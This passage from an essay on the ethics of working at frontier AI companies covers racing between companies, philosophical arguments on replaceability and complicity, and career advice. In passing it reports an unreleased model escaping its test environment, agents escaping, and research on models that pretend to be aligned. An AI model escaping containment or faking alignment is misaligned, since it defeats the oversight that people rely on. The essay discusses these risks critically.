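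The sixth company can still make the world safer by influencing the other five. If its example cuts each one's chance of a mistake from 10% to 9%, the total risk falls slightly below 41%. But if its arrival makes them hurry and raises each one's chance to 11%, the total reaches 47%. So a small effect on rivals decides whether the careful company has helped, and the records of three companies give some idea of which effect to expect.

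### What the founders intended

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year, Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI in an email to Elon Musk, writing that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and to start helping that project.

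Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to work on the largest models while giving priority to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were thus both founded by people worried about who was leading the field, and both became companies trying to lead it. Other people might have founded similar companies with less interest in safety, and Google and its rivals would have gone on building AI in any case. But Altman's email shows how the replaceability argument can apply to companies. Somebody who thinks the technology is coming anyway can use that belief to justify joining the race at almost any time.

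### Promises and pauses

Anthropic has sometimes held back a model it could have released. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to offer Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The company sacrificed the chance to be first, but the public race still started within months.

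In 2023 Anthropic also said it planned to commit to developing models beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Andy Matuschak, in his reading notes on the 2023 statement (*Anthropic*), had complained that it did not discuss incentives. He expected founders, funders and employees to have enormous reasons to speed up, and he asked why other companies would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

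Both companies then slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* quotes the company's view that this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also cancelled a planned release that month, after the model did worse than its predecessor on safety tests.

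No law required any of this, so restraint is possible despite competition. But OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had escaped, whereas a policy with thresholds is meant to stop a company before an accident.

Amodei's September essay produced the clearest case of one company influencing others. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and called for companies and then governments to coordinate a slower pace. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind soon backed the proposal, and that OpenAI made the same commitment about evaluators. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

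A company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by slowing down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not fully kept even their promise to give evaluators access, because they have secrets to protect. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence, and that the practices are nowhere near good enough to make this worthwhile.

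### Has anything changed since October?

The proposals have become more specific. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that companies agree on a common limit to their models' capability and not exceed it until they can monitor the models better. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame pointed out that companies test on different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that the company must keep building smarter AI.

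Anthropic announced on the same day, 30 November, that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the meantime, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, so Anthropic's safety researchers can use each new model first, which is a small example of differential technological development. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

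Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much a 14-day delay for each generation of AI systems would reduce the risk. If there were six more generations before AI systems escaped human control, the delays would total 84 days. If a year's delay cuts the risk by two percentage points, 84 days would cut it by almost half a point, but only if nobody else moved ahead in the meantime. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its competitors do.

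In November the blogger Scott Alexander argued against asking companies to stop on their own and raise the alarm, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in favour of it. The effect of stopping depends largely on how far ahead the company is. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead stopped and its rivals carried on unchanged, the frontier would be delayed by at most three months, which is worth half a point on the same assumption. If the second-placed company stopped, there might be no delay at all. A larger benefit would have to come from frightening governments or rivals into stopping too, and nobody can calculate that from the companies' positions.

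Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. The same article quotes a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He thinks Amodei's rules would let companies that can afford many lawyers write the law and shut out everyone else. If he is right, a careful company's norms could reduce the number of rivals without making those that follow the norms any safer.

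Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, describing it to investors as a risk in its stock market listing documents. It released its latest models on schedule ten days before the listing, and no outsider could check the original training date. The listing was also the largest on record, which is awkward by the standard of Expert 5, who in 2023 thought it unacceptable even to make AI companies look profitable.

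Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be most informative if a competitor had caught up by then, because the company gave up its promise to pause in that situation.

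## Is it wrong to join a dangerous project in order to make it less dangerous?

Anthropic defends its part in the AI race partly on the grounds that less careful companies would be racing anyway, and a graduate can defend taking a job at a company like Anthropic in the same way. Even if she calculates that taking the job would do more good than harm, she may wonder whether that is enough to make it right. Philosophers were debating this question long before today's chatbots existed, mostly through two examples, one about an unemployed chemist and the other about a botanist.

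### George and Jim

Bernard Williams invented the case of George for his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a PhD in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the work along faster. He confides that this rival's zeal is partly why he wants George to take the job.

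Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty randomly chosen Indians to discourage protest. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of the prisoners himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen can go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the prisoners are begging him to accept.

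A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce overall, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George. He called Jim's case "different, and harder", and thought the utilitarian was probably right about it. But he denied that the answer was obvious, or that Jim could find it just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

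Williams thought both utilitarian answers depended on "negative responsibility", the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if Jim refuses, he is responsible for twenty deaths. Williams objected that this leaves out Pedro, who has intentions of his own. The captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

George's case also involves his integrity, since opposing chemical weapons may be one of the deep projects that Williams thought nobody should have to drop because of a calculation. Williams objected that if George took the job, his actions would no longer come from his own convictions. This objection goes beyond George's distress, which a utilitarian can count as one more harm, usually a small one.

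Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, defends utilitarianism against the integrity objection. A utilitarian might also advise George to refuse. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, examined the history of chemical weapons research, beginning with poison gas in the First World War. He judged the research wrong by utilitarian standards as well as by deontological ones, which forbid some acts even when they would do more good than harm. Williams stipulated that George's rival would do more harm, but a real chemist would have to guess whether a rival would.

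Williams left open why Jim's case differs from George's, but he suggested that it may matter whether the people at risk are real and present, or hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. By that standard, a person who builds AI is more like George, since no one in immediate danger is asking her to take the job. But far more lives may be at stake than in Jim's case, so she can't simply adopt the verdict from either case.

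### MacAskill's Strong Claim

MacAskill used both cases in defending what he calls the Strong Claim, that it is often ethically better to take a well-paid but morally controversial job and donate much of the salary than to take a lower-paid job that nobody objects to. His examples of controversial jobs include work for oil companies and arms manufacturers, and speculation on wheat that makes food prices less stable for the poor. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp.

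People who object to causing harm for a greater good usually cite the case of a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the patient's organs to save five others. MacAskill agrees that the surgeon acts wrongly, but he thinks many controversial jobs are different, for one of two reasons.

Sometimes taking a harmful job leaves nobody worse off than if someone else had taken it. MacAskill's example is Sophie, who works at an oil company. Carbon dioxide slightly harms everyone, whoever emits it, and her donations make some people better off. He compares her to Jim, who shoots a man who would have died anyway, and adds that even Williams thinks Jim should shoot, though Williams's own "I suppose" is less firm.

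In other jobs, the harm falls on different people depending on who does the work. A wheat trader makes different trades from those her replacement would have made, so different people go hungry. Here MacAskill relies on the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm one foresees but doesn't intend, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. For example, a bomber may destroy a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. The benefit has to be much greater than the harm. MacAskill doubts that it would be right to cause 100 such deaths to save 101 people.

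MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis in factories he deliberately ran inefficiently, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. His example of integrity is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity than he would have by refusing the job on principle, and that anyone who rejects the Strong Claim has to explain why these two men acted well.

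They probably acted well, but we know that their plans worked. Other people must have taken jobs in terrible organisations with similar hopes and achieved nothing, but philosophers don't use them as examples.

### Do these conditions hold for someone who builds AI?

AI seems to fit MacAskill's condition about replacements better than wheat trading does. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have the same victims whoever built the system, so only the total risk matters, just as only total emissions matter for carbon dioxide. If the graduate takes a job building stronger models and adds no more risk than the runner-up would have, she makes nobody worse off.

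But the graduate may be better at the job than the runner-up. An oil engineer can be excellent without raising emissions, whereas an excellent capability researcher makes AI more capable, which is what the graduate fears. In the earlier example with invented numbers, five years of capability research added 3 in a million to the risk of catastrophe, or an expected 24,000 deaths among people now alive. If the runner-up would have done three-quarters as much, hiring the graduate instead adds about 6,000 of those expected deaths and slightly raises everyone's risk.

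She could still meet the condition if her presence lowered the risk by more than that in some other way, such as by making the company more careful. She would then be protecting the same people she endangers, so unlike the surgeon, she wouldn't be taking from one person to give to another. Donating her salary to fight malaria wouldn't have the same effect, because most of the people she endangered would get nothing in return.

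Schindler's own solution was to do the job badly. An AI researcher who copied him would have to deceive her colleagues for years, and sabotaging an experiment might make the system less safe. If she only worked slowly, the company could replace her with someone faster.

It is easier to argue that the graduate doesn't intend the harm. Her plan works best if no catastrophe happens, so a catastrophe isn't her means to anything. That would change if she hoped her work would cause a small disaster that frightened governments into acting, because she would then be relying on the harm. She also differs somewhat from George in intention, because his laboratory exists to produce weapons.

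MacAskill adds that a job doesn't violate someone's integrity if their objection to it rests on a mistake. Suppose a campaigner hates oil companies only because she cares about the climate. If she could help the climate more by working for one and donating her salary, he thinks integrity requires her to revise her objection. But the same reasoning could apply to George. If his commitment is to reducing the number of chemical weapons, he should take the job to keep the zealot out. Integrity gives him a reason to refuse only if his commitment is to take no part in making them. MacAskill grants Williams's verdict on George without saying which commitment George has. The graduate needs to know which kind of commitment she has before she can tell whether a job building AI would betray it.

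### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

MacAskill imagines asking the worst-off people in the world whether Sophie should take the oil job, and thinks they would all say yes if they understood the facts. Their hypothetical answer shows that her taking the job would be in their interest, but they haven't actually agreed to it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without consent, even if the patient would be wise to give it.

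On the other hand, people impose small risks on one another all the time. A driver endangers pedestrians, and nobody could drive if it required every pedestrian's permission. We accept this partly because most of us benefit from traffic, the law limits speeds, and insurers compensate the injured. A risk of 3 in a million from one researcher's five years of work is different, because everyone bears the combined risk from the whole profession, most people have no way to avoid it, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction.

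Laws could partly substitute for consent. A researcher whose employer keeps within limits set by an elected legislature can justify the work to the public better than one whose employer sets its own limits. But most of the eight billion people at risk can't vote in the country where the company operates.

People who want faster progress can answer that the sick haven't consented to a delay either. In medicine, though, a doctor needs a patient's permission to try a dangerous treatment but not to withhold one. To extend that rule to AI, we have to believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which utilitarians deny.

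### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover also doubted that belief. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), he described a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons, although he would prefer his country not to do such research. The scientist's excuse is that someone else would do the work if he didn't, and he is right. Glover pointed out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so it seems people could excuse almost any evil this way.

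Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed no one, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same principle, a capability researcher can't dismiss an added risk of 3 in a million, because 10,000 researchers who each add that much raise the risk by about three percentage points.

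This principle doesn't help when a replacement would have taken the same beans. Glover thought that asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help either. The scientist can reply that he takes "everyone" to mean everyone in his position, with an equally qualified person waiting to take the job, and the answer is then the same as for him alone.

Glover put more weight on side effects. If the scientist refuses, he can look for useful research that the other applicants might never have done. A principled refusal may also change how colleagues see weapons work, whereas an applicant who is turned down would only complain about the job market. In Glover's words, "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If the scientist takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he may become deceitful in the rest of his life, and he will look like a hypocrite if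 he campaigns against the research.

These effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer may influence nobody by refusing. Glover accepted the excuse in such a case. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's declaration that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Someone who follows this principle avoids taking part in wrongdoing himself, but Glover thought that other people would probably suffer as a result.

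Glover also answered Williams, arguing that people can decide that some of their moral feelings are mistaken without losing their integrity, as an atheist can ignore the guilt he still feels about missing church. Glover would admire a Jim who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but would think he had made the wrong choice.

Glover's conclusion is harder to accept for a whole group. Suppose a company needs 50 engineers to build a dangerous model, and 60 qualified people are willing to do it. If one refuses, the company can still fill its 50 places, so each engineer it hires can truthfully say that refusing alone would have changed nothing. But if 11 refuse, the company is one short and can't build the model, so the 50 it hires can't truthfully say that refusing together would have changed nothing.

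In practice, an engineer rarely knows how many others will refuse. If she thought every number of refusals among the other 59 was equally likely, from none to all, there would be a 1 in 60 chance that exactly ten would refuse, in which case her own refusal would stop the project. That estimate is much too high for most companies, but even a small chance can be enough reason to refuse when so much is at stake. Glover also described "spirals", in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way, so an early refusal may have more effect than it seems to at the time.

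### Does the excuse have a limit?

In July 2015, *If you want to do the most good*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, criticised MacAskill for relying on an argument that could justify any job, from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb. Someone only has to believe that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and that they would do less harm or more good than that person. Most people who do terrible things think well of themselves, and even Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools.

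Reputation can't set the limit either, since bankers were unpopular after the 2008 financial crisis while some Mexican teenagers wanted to become drug dealers. The post deliberately left aside MacAskill's moral reasons for excluding reprehensible careers, so it shows that replaceability doesn't set a limit, but not that he has none.

The post also described a bias that matters for people who join AI companies. Donors feel wholly responsible for the good they do, but less responsible for their employer's harm because they share the blame with many colleagues. A researcher may likewise remember the dangerous fault she fixed and think of the model itself as the work of a thousand other people.

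The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested in the comments that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, and that replaceability can excuse only work whose harms are indirect. The reply described ten hitmen who each give their victim a dose of poison. No dose is fatal alone, but together they kill him. If all ten doses were necessary, any of the hitmen could have saved the victim by withholding his. If nine would have been enough, no single hitman made a difference, but they still murdered him together.

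### Do safety staff share responsibility for what the company builds?

Some philosophers explain the hitmen's guilt by complicity, or shared responsibility for a wrong that other people commit. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many airmen took part that hardly any of them affected the outcome. On this view, a researcher who helps to build a dangerous model shares responsibility for it even if the runner-up for the job would have done the same work.

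Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Its seriousness depends on factors such as how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, what she knows and whether she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. They also think contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the best thing to do. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, some of the killers controlled refugee camps in what was then Zaire and took part of the food aid. Aid organisations had to either keep feeding murderers or abandon the refugees. Some left and others stayed.

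Safety staff at an AI company are in a similar position if the company is doing wrong. They don't want the harm, but their work may help the company cause it. If a researcher makes a model less dangerous and the company would have released it anyway, it would be strange to blame her for the remaining danger. But if the company releases it only because of her method, she has helped expose people to that danger.

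Her share also depends on her role. Someone whose approval the company needs before a release contributes more directly than someone who publishes research that every developer can use. A researcher who lets the company use her reputation to reassure politicians may add to its influence without working on a model. On Kutz's account, it also matters whether she sees herself as helping to build the product or as an inspector paid by the company, although employees can easily persuade themselves that they are inspectors.

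None of this shows that the company is doing wrong. People who think the risk of catastrophe is tiny, or that a delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, see no wrongdoing to be complicit in, while those who think all such work should stop see a great deal of it. The theories of complicity help only after people have settled that disagreement.

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, and he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. He moved to the American laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left within weeks. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

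In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled why colleagues with similar doubts had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work and wanted to put off the argument until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers.

Some who stayed in the project did try to influence it. In June 1945, a committee led by James Franck proposed showing the bomb to the world on uninhabited land before using it in war. In July, Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

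As far as anyone can tell, neither leaving nor staying changed that decision. Rotblat had also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his refusal couldn't influence them as Glover hoped refusals would. His refusal may have mattered more later. He became a leader of the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. But physicists who had stayed until the end also campaigned for arms control after the war, so he didn't have to leave to do that.

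Rotblat's case is better evidence about motives than about results. He joined for a reason that depended on events, and he left when it no longer applied. Most of his colleagues had started with the same reason but found new ones to stay. A graduate who joins an AI company because a less careful rival might otherwise develop advanced AI first could write down in advance what would show that this was no longer true. Otherwise, she may later find that curiosity and her career are enough to keep her there.

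### What 80,000 Hours advises

*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which 80,000 Hours first published in June 2017, is more cautious than MacAskill's paper, although he also helped to write this article. It grants that every career does some harm, since even good doctors make fatal mistakes. But by default it advises against any job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem greater.

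The reasoning is partly about rights and partly about error. People who conclude that a harmful job would do enormous good have probably overestimated the good, especially if they also stand to gain money or status. They may overlook damage to their character and to the reputation of their cause. A similar job without the harm is often available. 80,000 Hours also cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A graduate who is sure that only results matter should therefore allow that she may be wrong.

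The guide gives rough numbers for exceptions. Benefits about 100 times as large as the harm may justify a job that would otherwise be wrong, although people's views on the right multiple range from about 10 to over 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, 2 to 5 times may be enough. When the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, the guide usually advises against the job if the people who lose out haven't consented or if the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

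In the earlier example, if the five years of capability research were certain to lead to an ordinary safety career, the benefit would be nearly five times the harm. With a 42% chance of that career, it would be twice the harm. So a capability job might pass the test for side effects, but the benefit is far short of 100 times the harm, and the people at risk haven't consented. By the guide's standards, she should probably turn the job down.

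80,000 Hours is more open to joining a harmful industry to improve it, but advises caution and consulting someone outside the industry. It prefers roles that don't directly cause the harm, which favours a safety team over a team that trains stronger models. Its guide also rules out dishonesty and covering up a colleague's misconduct, even for the sake of important work.

### What each moral view permits

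A strict utilitarian would not rule out any of these jobs in principle, but would require the graduate to take whichever lowers the total risk most. If that is a capability job, she has to take it, even if it damages her sense of who she is. She may also have to keep her reasons to herself. Glover thought that people who justifiably act on the argument "someone else will do it" should sometimes not publicise it, because others would copy it carelessly.

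Someone who believes in rights must first decide whether exposing people to a small chance of death violates their rights. If it does, she must refuse capability work unless the benefits are overwhelming, even if someone else would take the job. If only large or certain harms violate rights, she can then ask whether she intends the harm and whether the benefits greatly exceed it. She could usually accept a safety job on either view, as long as it didn't require her to mislead the public or help release a model that should be withheld.

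On Williams's view, the answer can differ for two people offered the same job. A person who has built her life around not helping to create powerful AI may refuse even a safety post, although a worse candidate will fill it. Someone whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe can accept the post without compromising her integrity.

People who take complicity seriously can also accept joining a dangerous project to make it safer, but they can't claim credit for fixing a model's faults while disclaiming responsibility for the rest of it. If the company is doing wrong, they share in that wrong for as long as they stay, and they should leave when they contribute to more harm than they prevent.

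## Should a safety-minded researcher work at a frontier AI company?

A graduate who decides that a safety job at a frontier AI company is morally acceptable still has to ask whether she would do more good elsewhere. The fullest published advice is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation substantially rewrote in August 2024. 80,000 Hours sums up its view as "it's complicated" and recommends neither joining nor staying away. The organisation thinks such a job is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs could do extreme harm.

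### Which jobs 80,000 Hours favours

The review favours technical safety research, some AI governance research, work on a company's own rules for releasing models, and information security, which includes preventing the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). 80,000 Hours thinks people in these jobs can lower AI risk even if their employer raises it overall. A safety researcher at a frontier company can use stronger models and more computing power than elsewhere, and someone who writes release rules can talk to the people who must follow them.

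80,000 Hours warns readers away from most other jobs at these companies. These include research on larger or more efficient models, as well as sales, marketing, fundraising, recruitment and operations, because anything that helps the company succeed probably speeds up its work. A recruiter who finds ten excellent capability researchers may well advance AI more than any one of them. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to be enthusiastic about helping it succeed. It also considers some support jobs useful, such as helping a safety team work with the rest of the company.

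These recommendations follow a rule of thumb against work that has speeding up AI as one of its primary effects. 80,000 Hours considers the rule reasonable while nobody knows how to build very powerful systems safely, but doesn't treat it as absolute. Because the rule covers only primary effects, it allows alignment research that also speeds up the field, and 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this research still lowers risk on balance. According to the review, training larger base models sped up AI the most, while fine-tuning them or building applications did so less. That ranking may be out of date, since later stages of training can now make models much more capable.

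The employer matters more for some jobs than for others. Protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful whichever company owns it, but a press officer does good only if the company deserves the trust she wins for it. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to judge a company by costly actions, such as what it spends on safety, and to remember that its employees tend to be people who believe in its decisions. Its review discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This connection is a reason to read the review with some caution, although the review warns people away from most jobs at these companies.

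People who take a job at a frontier AI company should keep friends and contacts outside it, save enough money to quit, and watch for changes to their role. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other jobs instead. It also says that hoping to change a company's culture, a common justification for taking a capability job, probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

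### A philosopher who joined Anthropic

In November 2025, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI, moved to Anthropic. He was hired to help design the character of its model Claude and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He explained his decision in a long essay, in which he was unusually frank about his new employer.

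He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic itself could be the cause. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe. The plan relied on luck or on weaker AI systems solving the problem, and he considers it nowhere near good enough. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its rivals to build superintelligence on present knowledge.

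He joined anyway, partly because he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A careful developer can publish research on the strongest models, show the public how they misbehave and support regulation, and he judges that these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that such comparisons can mislead, because if Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would all be doing something else. He is also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when it would be very expensive.

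However, he would not treat the answer as decisive. He thinks it could be right for him to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good, provided his own work did more good than harm. He admits that an employee normally adds to whatever her employer is doing, so a person who joins a harmful company needs a specific reason to think she is an exception. A researcher who finds dangerous faults has a much stronger reason than an engineer who trains larger models and informally argues for caution.

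The most damaging objection he raises is that his own job, writing instructions for AI systems, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. One would probably come from a system that disobeyed its instructions, and getting a system to obey an instruction not to take over the world is much harder than writing one. He gives this argument some weight but thinks the job is worth trying, because instructions for very capable systems may also be hard to get right. He also expects to learn how AI development works in practice after years of writing about it from a distance. If the objection is right, though, a talented engineer might reduce the risk more by working on obedience.

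### If everyone reasoned the same way

Some people compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two companies does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if both hold back. On some theories of rational choice, a company should choose as though it were also choosing for every company that reasons the way it does. Under these theories, if its rivals reason the same way it does, it should hold back, because they will too.

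The philosopher considers this argument in a footnote and doesn't think it requires Anthropic to stop. His reason is that some companies seem ready to continue whatever others do, so their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic uses. He is right about those companies, but the argument could still apply to the rest. If three of five companies reason the same way, each is in effect deciding for all three, and three companies stopping would slow AI more than one would.

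The philosopher notes that similar theories could apply to individuals, but he doesn't work out what they would imply. Hundreds of safety researchers face the same kind of choice and may find the same reasons persuasive. One more at Anthropic makes little difference to the field, but if they all go, governments and non-profits lose the people who could check the company's work. He agrees that Anthropic already has a large share of the field's talent, and that this could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He is willing to add to the problem because he thinks his work is notably more useful at Anthropic. That reason doesn't apply to someone who could test models equally well at a government institute.

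He also settled what he could say in public before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some friction, and says that no longer being able to publish as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. A reader asked why he hadn't signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific agreement on its safety and strong public support. He replied that he was unsure how much public support such development should need, and that he might still sign. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed the call.

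### The case for staying out

One critic tells every engineer who asks that they should not work at a frontier AI company, even on safety. He argues that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses that research without solving the hardest problems. He grants that they have done valuable work on interpretability and on models that pretend to be aligned. But a company will use any finding that also improves its products, and a researcher who makes an important discovery may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

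The critic doubts that insiders could warn the public in time. Junior employees probably won't see the most sensitive information. A whistleblower may get only one chance, because the company can move her away from secret work afterwards. There may also be no one piece of evidence that would convince outsiders, so she could wait too long for a clearer sign. Steering the company is harder still, because a newcomer would have to gain a senior position, keep her own views, oppose the company's financial interests and survive the reaction.

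He also rejects joining a frontier company to learn, saying that these companies hire people who can already do good research and offer them little mentoring. This argument is persuasive for an experienced engineer, who could use her skills at a non-profit immediately, but less so for someone who wants to study problems that appear only in unreleased models.

His case is weakest where he infers the safety researcher's effect from the company's, because her work can still reduce the danger of models that the company would have released anyway. He may be able to show that some safety projects do more harm than good, but to justify "always no" he would have to show this for all of them.

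Others who fear extinction take a position between his and the philosopher's. They accept taking a safety job if the applicant has checked that the work really is about safety, but condemn taking a capability job to build career capital. They argue that only a few hundred to a few thousand people directly push the frontier forward, and that anyone who needs experience with AI can get it without joining them. In a forum discussion of that position, another participant preferred to judge a project by how much it advances safety relative to capability, and thought it unrealistic to keep safety methods from the companies that have to use them. Both sides would tell the graduate to examine the project itself, because a team with "safety" in its name may do something else.

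### Where else could she work?

80,000 Hours lists many alternatives, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments can't match frontier AI companies' salaries, so a good applicant for a government job may be hard to replace. Think tanks such as RAND study policy, and non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research test models or develop ways to control them. University groups also do safety research. Somebody who mainly needs engineering experience can work for a company that applies AI to a field such as medicine without trying to build the most powerful systems.

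The critic of frontier jobs thinks the most urgent gaps are in policy and technical governance, where someone has to prepare workable proposals before politicians want them. Working at a frontier company has the clearest advantage for work that requires unreleased models or changes how the company trains or protects its models. Outsiders can already test released models and draft regulations. The advantage of working inside will shrink if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises about access for outside evaluators.

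A graduate can also do both kinds of job, one after the other. Independent evaluators may worry about someone's history at a company, especially if she still owns its shares, but Jade Leung, who led governance at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges employees of frontier companies to use their influence while they still have it, and gives three examples: Leung; Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group; and a group of current staff whose complaints about OpenAI's political activities led to clarifications and commitments from the company. Leung and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when they did what 80,000 Hours praises, though their time there may have helped.

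### Do people keep their aims once they are inside?

Value drift is a change in a person's aims or beliefs caused by their surroundings and incentives rather than by arguments they would endorse. Some people warned 80,000 Hours about this while it was preparing its review. 80,000 Hours thinks that a complete reversal is unlikely at companies whose leaders share some of the concern, but that a newcomer could gradually come to take the risks less seriously. One cause is motivated reasoning, in which people accept weak arguments for a conclusion they want and look hard for faults in arguments against it.

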